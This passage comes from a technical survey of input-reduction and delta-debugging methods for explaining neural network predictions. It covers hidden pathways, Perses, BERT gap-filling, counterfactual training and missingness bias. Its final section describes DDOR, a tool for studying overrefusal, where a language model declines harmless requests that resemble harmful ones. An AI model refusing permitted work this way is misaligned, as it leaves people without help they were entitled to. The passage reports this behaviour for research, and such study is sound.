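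This is evidence that the way researchers remove information can change which components appear responsible. Deleting or masking a word is closer to adding noise than to replacing it with another word, because the result is often unlike any ordinary prompt. But noise is meant to break the model's behaviour, so a deletion that preserves the output could be less disruptive.

A model's components interact, as words do. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring layers together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. A test that changes one component at a time could therefore miss a computation that depends on several.

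### Internal states that a model does not reach by itself

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that three common ways of changing a model's internal states can produce states outside its natural range. Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs but affect the output after the intervention.

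They give an example with a state of four numbers, *h*₁ to *h*₄. Three units read the state, each outputting zero if its total is negative:

- unit 1: 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: *h*₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄

The network predicts class A if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. To turn B into A, a researcher subtracts the average B state from the average A state, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds the result to each B state.

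| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both changes succeed, so the final class doesn't distinguish them. But the first works only through unit 3, which is never active on a natural state, while the second works through unit 1, which the network also uses for one of the natural A states.

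Grant and colleagues had no general way to tell harmful departures from harmless ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a test for this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' ordinary answers did not change. They could then switch the pathways off after an intervention to see whether its success depended on them. Like Holmes and colleagues with their planted bugs, Liu and Chen knew the true cause because they had planted it themselves.

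Wrong routes often didn't show up as unusual internal states. Liu and Chen measured how well a detector ranked wrong-route successes above genuine ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from natural states scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-route successes tended to look more natural than the genuine ones.

Their own detector looks at what happens later in the network. It records the range of each later neuron in natural runs with the same output, then repeats the altered run with every neuron held within its range. Write *D* for the gap between the scores of the two possible answers and *D′* for the gap after this clamping. The detector calculates

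max(0, sign(*D*) × (*D* − *D′*)) / median |*D*| on natural inputs

This is the share of a typical natural gap that disappears when the neurons have to stay in their usual ranges. The detector scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the detector scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Also comparing combinations of neurons raised all of these scores, but one model's score on the pronoun task stayed close to chance.

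In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended strongly on out-of-range activity. But the detector caught at most 2.6% of the successes that used planted in-range pathways, so the 0.8% figure doesn't rule out hidden in-range pathways.

Wrong routes became much more common when Liu and Chen used an optimiser to search for successful interventions in models with planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions that pushed neurons out of range relied mainly on those pathways. Input reduction also searches for whatever preserves an output, so it might favour unusual routes too. The comparison is imperfect because these interventions overwrite the network's internal states, whereas deleting words lets the network compute its own.

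### What a direct test would look like

A direct test would compare the components responsible for the model's output on the original input with those responsible for its output on the reduced version. For the toy sentiment model, switching off the second rule is enough to make this comparison. The model still labels "Not bad, funny" as positive but no longer labels "funny" as positive, so the two outputs have different causes.

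For a trained network, the test could go as follows:

1. Reduce an input and confirm that the output is the same.
2. Replace a surviving word with a plausible alternative in both versions. In the `onCreate` method, this could mean changing the name of the inner call to that of another Android method.
3. If the output changes in both versions, restore one component at a time and record how much of the original output returns. Compare the results for the two versions.
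4. Run the reduced input again with later neurons held within their ranges on ordinary inputs that give the same output, and check whether the output survives.

If replacing a word changes the output only in the reduced input, the full input had other clues that were enough without that word. The network may still have used the word in the full input, so this result alone wouldn't prove that the two inputs trigger different computations.

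The comparison also needs a baseline, because even two human-written prompts for the same fact activate partly different units. The difference between the full and reduced inputs should therefore be compared with the differences between pairs of ordinary inputs that give the same output. Deliberately adding a pathway that responds only to reduced inputs would show whether the test can detect a change in computation.

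None of these studies makes this comparison. Rabin and colleagues checked whether surviving tokens had received high attention in the original program, but not whether the same components produced the prediction. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) patches internal states between clean and corrupted prompts, but leaves out deletions because they change the number of tokens, so the positions no longer match. Researchers could probably get around this by matching each surviving token to its counterpart in the original, or by comparing only the final position, where a language model produces its next token. Masking words instead of deleting them would keep the positions aligned, but would produce a different reduced input.

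The tools for describing internal states can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Many researchers use dictionaries, which break a state into a small number of learned features. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, show that unfamiliar inputs can change which directions in a model's internal space are most active. A dictionary trained on ordinary inputs then describes the states less faithfully. If the features found for a reduced input differed from those found for the original, the cause could be the dictionary rather than a change in the computation. Lim and colleagues correct for this by realigning the dictionary using unlabelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs, and reduced inputs could serve as those examples.

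When a reduced input triggers a different computation from the original, how much the difference matters depends on the claim. Grant and colleagues and Liu and Chen both make this point about interventions. The difference refutes the claim that the model called the full text positive because of "funny", but doesn't affect the claim that "funny" is enough for a positive label.

Researchers could also make the comparison during the search, using an oracle that accepts a deletion only if the same components remain responsible. Software testers already use oracles that check more than the final result. *Test-case Reducers Are Underappreciated Debugging Tools* describes making a reducer take account of the number of instructions a program executes, and Zeller's stricter oracle for flex checked the chain of function calls. A similar oracle for a neural network would probably leave longer reduced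 inputs, as Zeller's did, and it would need many extra model runs for every candidate.

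## Keeping reduced inputs valid or plausible, and what it costs

Checking a network's components after every deletion would be slow and would require access to its internals. Restricting the inputs that the search tries is usually simpler. For code, the search can make only deletions that leave a legal program. For text and images, it can fill each gap with something plausible.

### Deleting branches of the syntax tree

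A parser turns a program into a tree in which a method branches into statements and each statement branches into expressions. Hierarchical delta debugging runs ddmin on this tree level by level. Deleting a node removes everything below it, so deleting a statement also removes its brackets and semicolon. This avoids the problem in the "(not bad)" example, where ddmin never deleted the two brackets together. But the search may still try to delete something the grammar requires, such as the condition of an `if` statement.

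Perses, a later tool, uses the grammar to rule out such deletions:

1. Parse the program into a tree.
2. At each node, check whether the grammar allows the program without that node's branch.
3. If it does, and the oracle accepts the shorter program, delete the whole branch.
4. Repeat until no more nodes can go, because one deletion can make another possible.

The result is 1-tree-minimal, meaning that deleting any remaining node would make the program invalid or change the output.

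*Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) compared Perses with token-by-token ddmin on Code2Vec and Code2Seq, the two method-naming networks from the SIVAND experiments. The comparison used 350 Java methods, including 100 with rare names and 50 that were about 100 lines long. Every candidate that Perses tried was valid, compared with about 10% for ddmin. Perses also removed about 20% more tokens on average, with about 30% more for long methods and 5% more for those with rare names.

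Perses took about eight minutes on a long method, and ddmin took about 17. These times exclude loading the network, which Perses had to do at every step and ddmin only once. *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, 2022), a single-author version of the study, also mentions that ddmin sometimes got stuck when several subsets preserved the prediction. A timer then moved it on to the next step, which may have left some results longer than necessary.

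One example, a 30-token `main` method, shows why the grammar helps. Code2Seq still predicted `main` from both of these reduced versions:

- ddmin: `void f(String[]args) { (""); (args); }`
- Perses: `void f(String args) { }`

To get rid of `("");`, ddmin would have had to delete four tokens together. Perses deletes a statement as a unit.

### Whether validity costs length

Requiring validity cannot make the shortest possible result any shorter, because an unrestricted search could also choose any valid remnant. But neither ddmin nor Perses is guaranteed to find the shortest result. In this experiment, ddmin stopped early often enough that Perses, which is restricted to valid programs, produced shorter ones.

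However, both networks need code that parses, so ddmin's final programs had to parse too, and the experiment compared only valid results. It shows that searching only among valid programs works better than trying everything and rejecting what doesn't parse. The variable-misuse networks in the SIVAND experiments accept broken code, so for them a grammar would rule out some reduced programs that preserve the prediction. Rabin and colleagues did not test Perses on those networks, so it is unknown how much longer the results would be if they had to parse. Suneja and colleagues also used ddmin, and their compilable programs shrank less than SIVAND's, but a better search might have removed more.

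The two searches keep many but not all of the same features. In the 2022 study, a token counts as "key" for a method name if it appears in at least half of the reduced methods with that name. For Code2Vec and the ten most common names, Perses produced 46 key tokens and ddmin 50, with 33 in common. The table shows three of the names.

| Method name | Key in both | Key only with ddmin | Key only with Perses |
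|---|---|---|---|
| `equals` | `boolean`, `Object`, `o`, `obj` | `if`, `other`, `instanceof`, `Stock` | `return` |
| `onCreate` | `void`, `savedInstanceState`, `onCreate` | `Bundle`, `if` | `super` |
| `hashCode` | `int`, `result` | `hashCode`, `0`, `null` | `Override`, `final`, `prime` |

The choice of search can change what a reader concludes. For `hashCode`, the tokens that ddmin keeps suggest that Code2Vec copies the name from another call in the body, while those that Perses keeps suggest that it recognises the usual formula, in which programmers multiply by a constant called `prime`.

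As in the SIVAND experiments, some tokens may remain only because the code has to parse. For Code2Seq, the return type `void` was the only key token for `init` with both searches and for `setUp` with Perses.

Rabin and colleagues also checked whether the key tokens matter in complete programs. They renamed one variable at a time to `var` and recorded how often the prediction changed. The two searches used slightly different samples.

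| Network and search | Any variable, full program | Key variable, full program | Any variable, reduced program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec, ddmin | 11.8% | 14.8% | 30.9% |
| Code2Vec, Perses | 10.7% | 18.1% | 46.6% |
| Code2Seq, ddmin | 13.0% | 19.3% | 50.2% |
| Code2Seq, Perses | 14.1% | 37.9% | 65.0% |

The middle column is the most useful because it covers ordinary code. Renaming key variables changed the prediction more often than renaming other variables, especially when the key variables were found with Perses, so the searches found features that the networks use in full programs. But most renamings of key variables left the prediction unchanged. The figures are higher for reduced programs, as expected, because deletion has already removed the other clues.

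A legal program can still be unfamiliar to the network. The method `void f(String args) { }` takes text and does nothing with it, and such methods are probably rare in the 9,000 GitHub projects used for training. Using Perses therefore doesn't resolve Hase and colleagues' objection that the network may have learned little about such inputs in training.

### Re-running the program that made the input

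Ordinary grammars can't express some validity rules, such as the rule that two lines of any length must match. *Validity-Preserving Delta Debugging via Generator Trace Reduction* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sign-up form that asks for a password twice. The two lines must match, and a bug occurs if the password contains "c". If both lines are "abc", a search that deletes one stretch of text at a time can't shorten the input, because every deletion makes the lines differ or removes the "c".

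Testers often produce such inputs with a generator, a program that makes random choices but always obeys the rules. Here the generator chooses a length, adds that many random letters, and writes the result twice. Ren and colleagues' tool, GReduce, shortens the record of these choices and then runs the generator again. If it drops the steps that added "a" and "b", the generator writes the one-letter password "c" on both lines. Sometimes the generator can't follow the shortened record exactly, because later choices depend on earlier ones.

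The table compares GReduce with Perses on three kinds of test input for ordinary software.

| Input | Size of result, as a share of Perses's | Time, as a share of Perses's |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 28.5% | 17.5% |
| Deep-learning models | 34.6% | 0.6% |
| JavaScript programs | 75.6% | 65.4% |

Stricter validity was again associated with shorter results, in a setting where invalid inputs usually can't trigger the bug. GReduce needs the generator and a record of how it made the input, and neither exists for a film review or a method that a person wrote. It might work for synthetic datasets, such as the buffer overflows that Suneja and colleagues used.

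### Filling the gaps with plausible words

Text has no grammar strict enough to keep a search away from strange sentences, so researchers have tried replacing deleted words with likely ones. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, used BERT to suggest words for a gap. They then averaged the classifier's output over the suggestions:

*f*(*y* | *x*₋ᵢ) = Σ *p*(*w* | *x*₋ᵢ) × *f*(*y* | *x* with *w* in place of word *i*)

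The sum runs over every word *w* in BERT's vocabulary, and *p* is the probability BERT gives *w* in that gap. The importance of word *i* is the difference between the log-odds of the model's original confidence and the log-odds of this average, where the log-odds of a probability *q* is log₂(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

One example is the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier labelled positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a meaningless padding token lowered this to 0.890, which made the comma seem important. Replacing it with words suggested by BERT gave 0.977 for "a" and 0.457 for "not". But BERT gave "not" a probability of only 0.002, so it lowers the weighted average by only about 0.001. Over 500 explanations, filling in BERT's suggestions reduced the average score of neutral words from 0.175 to 0.053.

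The computation required rises steeply with the number of gaps. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so computing the exact sum takes 30,522 runs of the classifier for one gap and over 900 million for two. Kim and colleagues skipped words with a probability below 1 in 100,000. Hase and colleagues drew ten random completions instead, but filling the gaps was still more than ten times slower than using other replacement functions.

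Fillers also need context. Kim and colleagues replaced no more than 20% of a sentence when testing their explanations, because BERT learned to fill gaps with most of the sentence visible. Input reduction often deletes much more. If only "did" remains of a question, the filler has to generate the rest, and the classifier's output is averaged over many unrelated questions. Using that average tests a stricter kind of sufficiency than deletion does.

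### When the filler puts the evidence back

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found a basic problem with filling, which is that it can restore the hidden word. When they hid "hot" in a sentence containing "hot air balloons", BERT guessed it with a probability of 0.9997, so the filled sentence was almost always the original one.

A short calculation shows the effect. Let *q* be the probability that the filler restores the original word, and *r* the classifier's average confidence with the other suggestions. Then

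*f*(*x*) − average = (1 − *q*) × (*f*(*x*) − *r*)

The drop in confidence is at most 1 − *q*, which is 0.0003 for "hot", however the classifier uses the word. Pham and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier's last layer with random values three times, and the scores of such words stayed near zero. Across three datasets, BERT guessed the missing word correctly 49% to 65% of the time.

For input reduction, the result could be worse than a low score, because a search could report a reduced input without "hot" even though the classifier's input still contained the word in nearly every test.

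Filling can also add evidence that wasn't in the original input. Suppose a filler usually completes "The film was ___" with "good". Hiding "dull" in a negative review then changes the label, while hiding "good" in a positive one changes nothing. The two words get very different scores even if the classifier gives them equal weight in opposite directions.

The same property can be useful when the filler offers real alternatives. For instance, replacing "Broncos" with other teams would help show whether the model uses the team's name.

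Kim and colleagues reported that replacing words using BERT explained predictions better than replacing them with zeros or an "unknown" token, but their measure also used BERT to replace words. Pham and colleagues repeated the test, adding plain deletion as a method and measuring the results in two ways. They removed the words that each method ranked highest, up to 20% of the text, and tracked the classifier's confidence, with lower scores indicating better explanations.

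| Dataset and measure | Ranking by filling | Ranking by deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, measured by deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews, measured by filling | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs, measured by deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs, measured by filling | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scores better when the measure removes words the same way the method does, so neither measure can show which method is better. Pham and colleagues then deleted or replaced the top-ranked words and retrained the classifier. Only one of six comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and in that one plain deletion did better.

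The result was different for LIME, which removes about half of the words at a time. Filling the gaps slightly but consistently improved its results in the retraining tests, but did not bring its explanations closer to the words people had marked as important. Input reduction also removes many words, so filling the gaps may help it more than it helps methods that score one word at a time, though Pham and colleagues did not test this.

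### Comparing replacement functions

Hase and colleagues tested which of the five replacement functions disturbs a model least. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on SNLI and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, using ten random seeds for each. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy with each function.

The two best rules were stopping the network from attending to the removed tokens and replacing them with BERT's or RoBERTa's mask token. The better of the two beat the third-best rule by a maximum of 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. For BERT on SST-2, setting the encodings to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than using the mask token. Marginalisation, which took the most computation, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule.

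Two differences may explain this order. BERT and RoBERTa processed many mask tokens during their general training, although the classifiers' own training data contained none. Blocking attention leaves the other words in their original positions, whereas deletion closes the gaps.

Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for familiarity, which is hard to measure directly. They take higher accuracy to mean that the altered text was less out-of-distribution. Every rule removed the same random tokens, so any difference in accuracy must come from what replaced them.

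But a replacement can lower accuracy without being unfamiliar. If a filler turns "The film was dull" into "The film was good", the classifier may correctly label the new sentence positive, but the test will count this as an error because the original label was negative. With 80% of the words missing, a filler will often produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Marginalisation's poor result may be due more to changed meaning than to unfamiliar input.

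A replacement can also raise accuracy by restoring information. Pham and colleagues measured how many percentage points of accuracy their classifiers lost when a single word was missing.

| Dataset | Word deleted | Word filled by BERT |
|---|---|---|
| SST, film reviews | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| e-SNLI, sentence pairs | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| MultiRC, questions about a passage | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Filling did at least as well as deletion here, whereas Hase and colleagues found the opposite when many words were missing. BERT often restores a single missing word exactly, which helps accuracy whether or not the classifier would have been accurate without the word. Pham and colleagues conclude from the small drops in accuracy that deleting one word isn't unnatural enough to matter. But a classifier's confidence can change a lot while its label stays correct, and many explanations depend on confidence.

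Random deletion also reveals little about the unusual fragments that input reduction tends to find. The comparison is good evidence that the replacement function affects a model's behaviour, and a reasonable basis for preferring attention masking or mask tokens to zeros, but it is weaker evidence about how familiar each kind of input is to the model.

Fluency doesn't guarantee familiarity either, as McCoy and colleagues' ordinary sentences about doctors and lawyers showed.

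### Rewriting a prompt instead of deleting from it

Language models can shorten a prompt by rewriting it. In *Prompt Minimization*, Juston, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested this on 60 prompts written by other language models, with an average length of 128 words. Their score gave equal weight to the length of the new prompt and the similarity between the answers to the old and new prompts. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares the encodings of the words in two texts.

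| Method | Remaining length, Llama-3.1-8B | Remaining length, Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the latest version repeatedly | 8% | 17% |
| Keeping several candidates and rewriting the best | 4% | 19% |
| Training the rewriter by trial and error | 22% | 25% |

The average BERTScore was between 0.88 and 0.90 in every case, but a score in this range does not guarantee that a rewrite keeps the prompt's content. In one example, the original prompt asked for an explanation of photosynthesis for 10th-grade students, covering chlorophyll, the Calvin cycle, stomata and the effects of deforestation. Llama's last rewrite was "Photosynthesis in 5 steps", which omits the students, stomata and deforestation and adds a five-step format that was not in the original. Its BERTScore was 0.889, slightly higher than the 0.882 for the first rewrite, which still mentioned the students and "real-world disruptions".

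The rewrites weren't always natural either. Qwen's trained rewriter rewrote the same prompt in a mix of English and Chinese, which had a BERTScore of 0.893. Juston and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore can miss nuances, and that a short prompt which reproduces one answer may fail when the task changes slightly.

A rewritten prompt is a weaker explanation than a reduced one. Rewriting includes no check that each remaining word is needed, and it can add words that weren't in the original prompt. A good rewrite shows that another prompt leads to a similar answer, which is useful for saving computation, but it doesn't show which parts of the original prompt the model used.

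### Deleting internal units instead of pixels

For images, delta debugging can also work inside the network, which avoids having to choose a colour for missing pixels. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies it to feature maps, which are grids that record where a learned pattern occurs in an image. In vision transformers, it uses the internal representations of image patches instead. The search sets groups of these units to zero and keeps the change if the network's top class stays the same. DD-CAM then combines the remaining units into a heat map over the image.

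The full search returns a 1-minimal set. For networks whose last layer simply adds up the contributions of the feature maps, Khadka and colleagues use a faster version that tests each unit once. They say this gives the same guarantee, but it can fail when some units count against the predicted class. Suppose the class's lead over its only rival starts at −3, and units A, B and C add 2, −3 and 5, for a total of 1:

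- Without A, the lead is −1, so A stays.
- Without B, the lead is 4, so B goes.
- With B gone, removing C as well leaves −1, so C stays.

The search returns A and C, but C alone gives a lead of 2. The search tested A before it deleted B, and deleting B made A unnecessary. A second pass would remove A.

Khadka and colleagues call zero a "natural reference value" because it represents the absence of activation. This is convincing when the last layer only adds contributions, since a zero then removes exactly one term from the sum. In a vision transformer, the remaining layers still process a zeroed patch, and it can receive attention unless it is explicitly masked. Khadka and colleagues did not test whether the later layers respond normally to so many zeros. Hase and colleagues got poor results when they zeroed word encodings, which is a reason for caution, although they changed the network's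 input and not its last layers.

DD-CAM had the best average result in 15 of 18 comparisons with similar heat-map methods, in tests on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks. On 1,000 chest X-rays, its overlap with the areas radiologists had marked was 0.263, compared with 0.181 for the next best method. Agreement with radiologists doesn't prove that the heat map is faithful, because a model can rely on something irrelevant to the diagnosis, as the cancer classifier did with rulers.

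DD-CAM's guarantee also applies to the internal units, not to the highlighted pixels. Each unit in the last layers usually combines information from a large part of the image, and enlarging the small grids to the size of the photograph blurs their edges. If the photograph were cropped to the highlighted area, the network could label it differently.

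## Training models on reduced inputs and checking explanations on natural ones

Grammars and fillers change the inputs but not the model. Researchers can instead train the model on reduced inputs, so that such inputs resemble its training data. They can also put the features left after reduction back into ordinary text and test whether those features still affect the model's behaviour.

### Counterfactual training, step by step

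Hase and colleagues call their method counterfactual training. It changes what happens to each batch of training examples:

1. Copy every example in the batch.
2. For each copy, pick at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.
3. Choose which tokens to keep at random, and remove the rest with a replacement function, such as blocking attention to them.
4. Give the copy the same label as the original.
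5. Update the model on the originals and the copies together.

Keeping the label may look like a mistake. If a positive review contains "not bad" and only "bad" survives, the model learns from a copy that pairs "bad" with "positive". But over many examples, the same fragment appears with different labels, and the usual training objective is at its best when the model's probabilities match their frequencies:

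*f*(*y* | *x_S*) = Pr(the label is *y*, given that the visible tokens are *x_S*)

If 70% of reviews with only "bad" visible are negative, the ideal model gives "negative" a probability of 0.7. Feng and colleagues' entropy training instead pushes the model towards equal probabilities, regardless of which label the fragment supports. In the sentiment dictionary example, the model could learn *f*(MASK) from masked copies.

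The deletions are random because finding a real explanation for every training example could require up to 1,000 times as many runs of the model. Hase and colleagues briefly tried using real explanations in the last pass through the data, but the explanations kept changing as the model learned, and the resulting models sometimes seemed no more robust than ordinary ones. Random deletion is therefore a compromise, and the inputs it produces rarely resemble the fragments that input reduction finds.

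The training raised BERT's accuracy on SNLI texts with randomly missing tokens by up to 22.9 percentage points. It also almost removed the differences between replacement functions. On complete texts, accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

The table also gives two scores for explanations, in percentage points. Sufficiency is the confidence lost when only the chosen tokens remain, so lower is better, and a negative score means confidence rose. Comprehensiveness is the confidence lost when the chosen tokens are removed, so higher is better. The explanations come from random search, which tries many random selections of tokens and returns the one with the best score. Each cell gives the ordinary model's value first and the counterfactually trained model's second.

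| Dataset | Accuracy | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.8 → 85.1 | −1.54 → 15.38 | 87.4 → 84.6 |
| SST-2 | 92.9 → 92.4 | −0.91 → 2.70 | 56.1 → 49.0 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 74.2 → 73.8 | −0.58 → −2.51 | 55.8 → 31.6 |
| MultiRC | 69.0 → 67.8 | −7.42 → −5.97 | 35.3 → 22.2 |
| FEVER, fact checking | 89.7 → 89.7 | −1.51 → −1.24 | 32.5 → 18.8 |
| Evidence Inference, medical trials | 58.8 → 57.4 | −17.05 → −12.69 | 42.8 → 26.5 |

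Comprehensiveness became worse on every dataset, and Sufficiency became worse on all but BoolQ.

### Why a worse score can be better evidence

An SNLI example has about 25 tokens, so keeping 5% leaves two. Two words rarely settle whether one sentence follows from another, yet on the ordinary model, random search could find selections that kept all of the original confidence on average, even with such short fragments included in the score. Hase and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar inputs, which make it easier to find some selection that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. Once the model has learned how little two words usually reveal, the search finds fewer selections that do this by accident, and the score gets worse.

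Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show that a high score can be poor evidence of a good explanation. They added a detector to a film-review classifier to recognise whether an input was a complete review, only the words an explanation had selected, or the review without those words. Complete reviews still went to the original classifier, but for a review without its selected words, the system reported almost no confidence in the original label. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based explanations and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly selected words, although the predictions and explanations for complete reviews had not changed.

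This deliberate manipulation worked only because fragments are easy to tell apart from complete reviews. An ordinary model could also treat the two differently without anyone intending it. Training on random masks doesn't rule out every manipulation. Jethani and colleagues' EVAL-X trains on such masks, but Hsia and colleagues obtained optimal scores from it with selections that encoded the label.

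A worse score is not good evidence by itself, since a bad explanation also gets one. The scores are useful for comparing explanations of one model, but not for deciding which of two models has the better explanations. Hase and colleagues say it would be a mistake to prefer ordinary models because they are "more easily explained". They prefer counterfactual training because it makes the explanations depend more on what the model learned from data, which was the point of their argument about social misalignment.

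### Whether this explains the right model

Counterfactual training, like Feng and colleagues' remedy, produces a new model, so it can't explain what the old one did. Hsia and colleagues make the same objection to ROAR.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, reply that developers should deploy the same model they measure. In training, they leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0% to 100%, in each example of the other half. They trained RoBERTa this way on 16 classification datasets and report no loss of performance on complete texts. When they masked every token, the new models did about as well as always guessing the most common class, and ordinary models did worse.

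Madsen and colleagues also tested whether masked inputs were still unfamiliar to the model. They recorded its internal states on randomly masked texts, then checked whether its states stayed within the same range when they masked the tokens that explanation methods had ranked as important. Only the models trained on masked inputs passed consistently. This is better evidence than accuracy on random deletions, because the masks were based on explanations. It still doesn't cover input reduction, which removes unimportant tokens and keeps the important ones. Passing also doesn't prove that an input is familiar, because the test could have missed a difference.

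Deploying the measured model helps a bank that is choosing next year's model, but not an applicant whom last year's model rejected.

### Training a model to output its own sufficient subset

Random masking also leaves open which features to remove and how many. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), whose classification of sufficiency appeared earlier, let the network learn this. In their method, sufficient subset training, the network outputs a prediction and a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. Features with a number of at least 0.5 form the subset *S*. The network then runs again with *S* unchanged and the other features replaced. Training minimises

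*L* = *L*(prediction) + *λL*(faithfulness) + *ξL*(size)

The prediction term is large when the network gets the label wrong, and the faithfulness term is large when the network gives the subset a different label from the full input. The size term adds up every feature's number, which discourages large subsets. The weights *λ* and *ξ* balance the terms. The replacement values can be fixed, random, or the most damaging ones an adversarial search can find within a small range of the originals.

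Bassan and colleagues compared these subsets with the ones Carter and colleagues' search finds for ordinary networks. The "sufficient" columns show the share of test inputs for which the subset preserved the prediction.

| Dataset | Size, trained | Size, searched | Sufficient, trained | Sufficient, searched | Accuracy change from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 1.4% | 2.4% | 99.3% | 98.1% | +0.15% |
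| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 0.9% | 90.4% | 84.6% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet | 0.46% | 0.15% | 80.9% | 77.3% | −4.7% |
| IMDB | 29.0% | 22.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | −0.89% |
| SNLI | 39.0% | 12.7% | 95.9% | 49.3% | −0.32% |

The trained networks preserved the prediction more often in every row, but usually with larger subsets. They were also far faster, taking about a ten-thousandth of a second for an ImageNet explanation, while the search took 262 seconds. Training needs at least twice the usual computation.

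The image tests held some pixels fixed and let the adversarial search change the others only slightly, so most of the photograph was still visible. The 0.46% for ImageNet is the share of pixels that had to stay fixed to keep these small changes from altering the label. The image results therefore don't describe remnants like the scattered pixels in Carter and colleagues' experiments. The IMDB and SNLI results are closer to input reduction because mask tokens replaced the other words.

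A subset that preserves the prediction can still be arbitrary. When Bassan and colleagues reduced *ξ* almost to zero on MNIST, the subsets settled at half the pixels. They believe the random initial weights selected this half, which happened to be enough, and that training then put little pressure on the model to change it. If so, the explanation depended on the random seed, which is the problem Hase and colleagues wanted to avoid.

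The network also selects the subset after processing the full input, so the positions of the kept features could encode the label, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's classifiers. A high sufficiency score can't rule this out.

### Correcting the outputs of an unchanged model

Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and correct its outputs on masked inputs to remove missingness bias, a systematic shift in a model's predictions when features are missing. In one brain scan, blacking out irrelevant patches changed a classifier's label from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

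To measure the bias, let *p*(*c*) be the share of complete inputs to which the model gives label *c*, and *q*(*c*) the share of masked inputs. Then

missingness bias = Σ *q*(*c*) ln(*q*(*c*) / *p*(*c*))

The sum runs over the labels and is zero when masking leaves each label's share of the predictions unchanged. If a model labels half of the complete scans "healthy" but 80% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19.

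Their method, MCal, takes the scores *z* that the model produces before turning them into probabilities and replaces them with

*Wz* + *b*

The method learns *W* and *b* from pairs of complete and masked inputs, so that the corrected scores for the masked version favour the label the model gave to the complete one. A model with four classes needs only 20 numbers for this. The training problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is worse than the best one. Sridhar and colleagues usually fit a separate correction for each share of missing features.

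The tests of MCal covered eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. The bias fell from 0.170 to 0.009 on one image dataset and from 0.102 to 0.00002 on one tabular dataset. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining the model did, while accuracy on complete inputs stayed about the same. But a single correction for all masking rates usually did worse than retraining.

These results show that a simple correction can remove much of the overall shift. They are weaker evidence about individual predictions, because the measure compares only totals. If masking changed as many predictions from "tumor" to "healthy" as from "healthy" to "tumor", the bias would be zero even though many predictions had changed.

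MCal's correction depends only on the model's scores, so a meaningless fragment and an informative one with the same scores get the same corrected scores. MCal can therefore offset a general drift towards "healthy", but it can't correct specifically for misplaced confidence in the odd fragments that input reduction finds. A reduced input found with the corrected scores also might not preserve the original model's label. MCal needs access to the scores, which some commercial language models do not provide.

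### Putting fragments back into natural prompts

A check on natural inputs needs neither retraining nor access to the model's scores. Zhou and colleagues carry out much of such a check in DDOR, a tool for studying overrefusal, in which a language model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. DDOR works as follows:

1. Apply delta debugging to a refused prompt, deleting whole sentences and then words for as long as the model still refuses.
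2. Ask GPT-4o to write fluent, harmless requests that contain the words of one or more of the resulting fragments.
3. Ask two other language models to rate how harmful each request is, and discard those that seem too harmful or too obviously safe.
4. Send the remaining requests to the original model and count the refusals.

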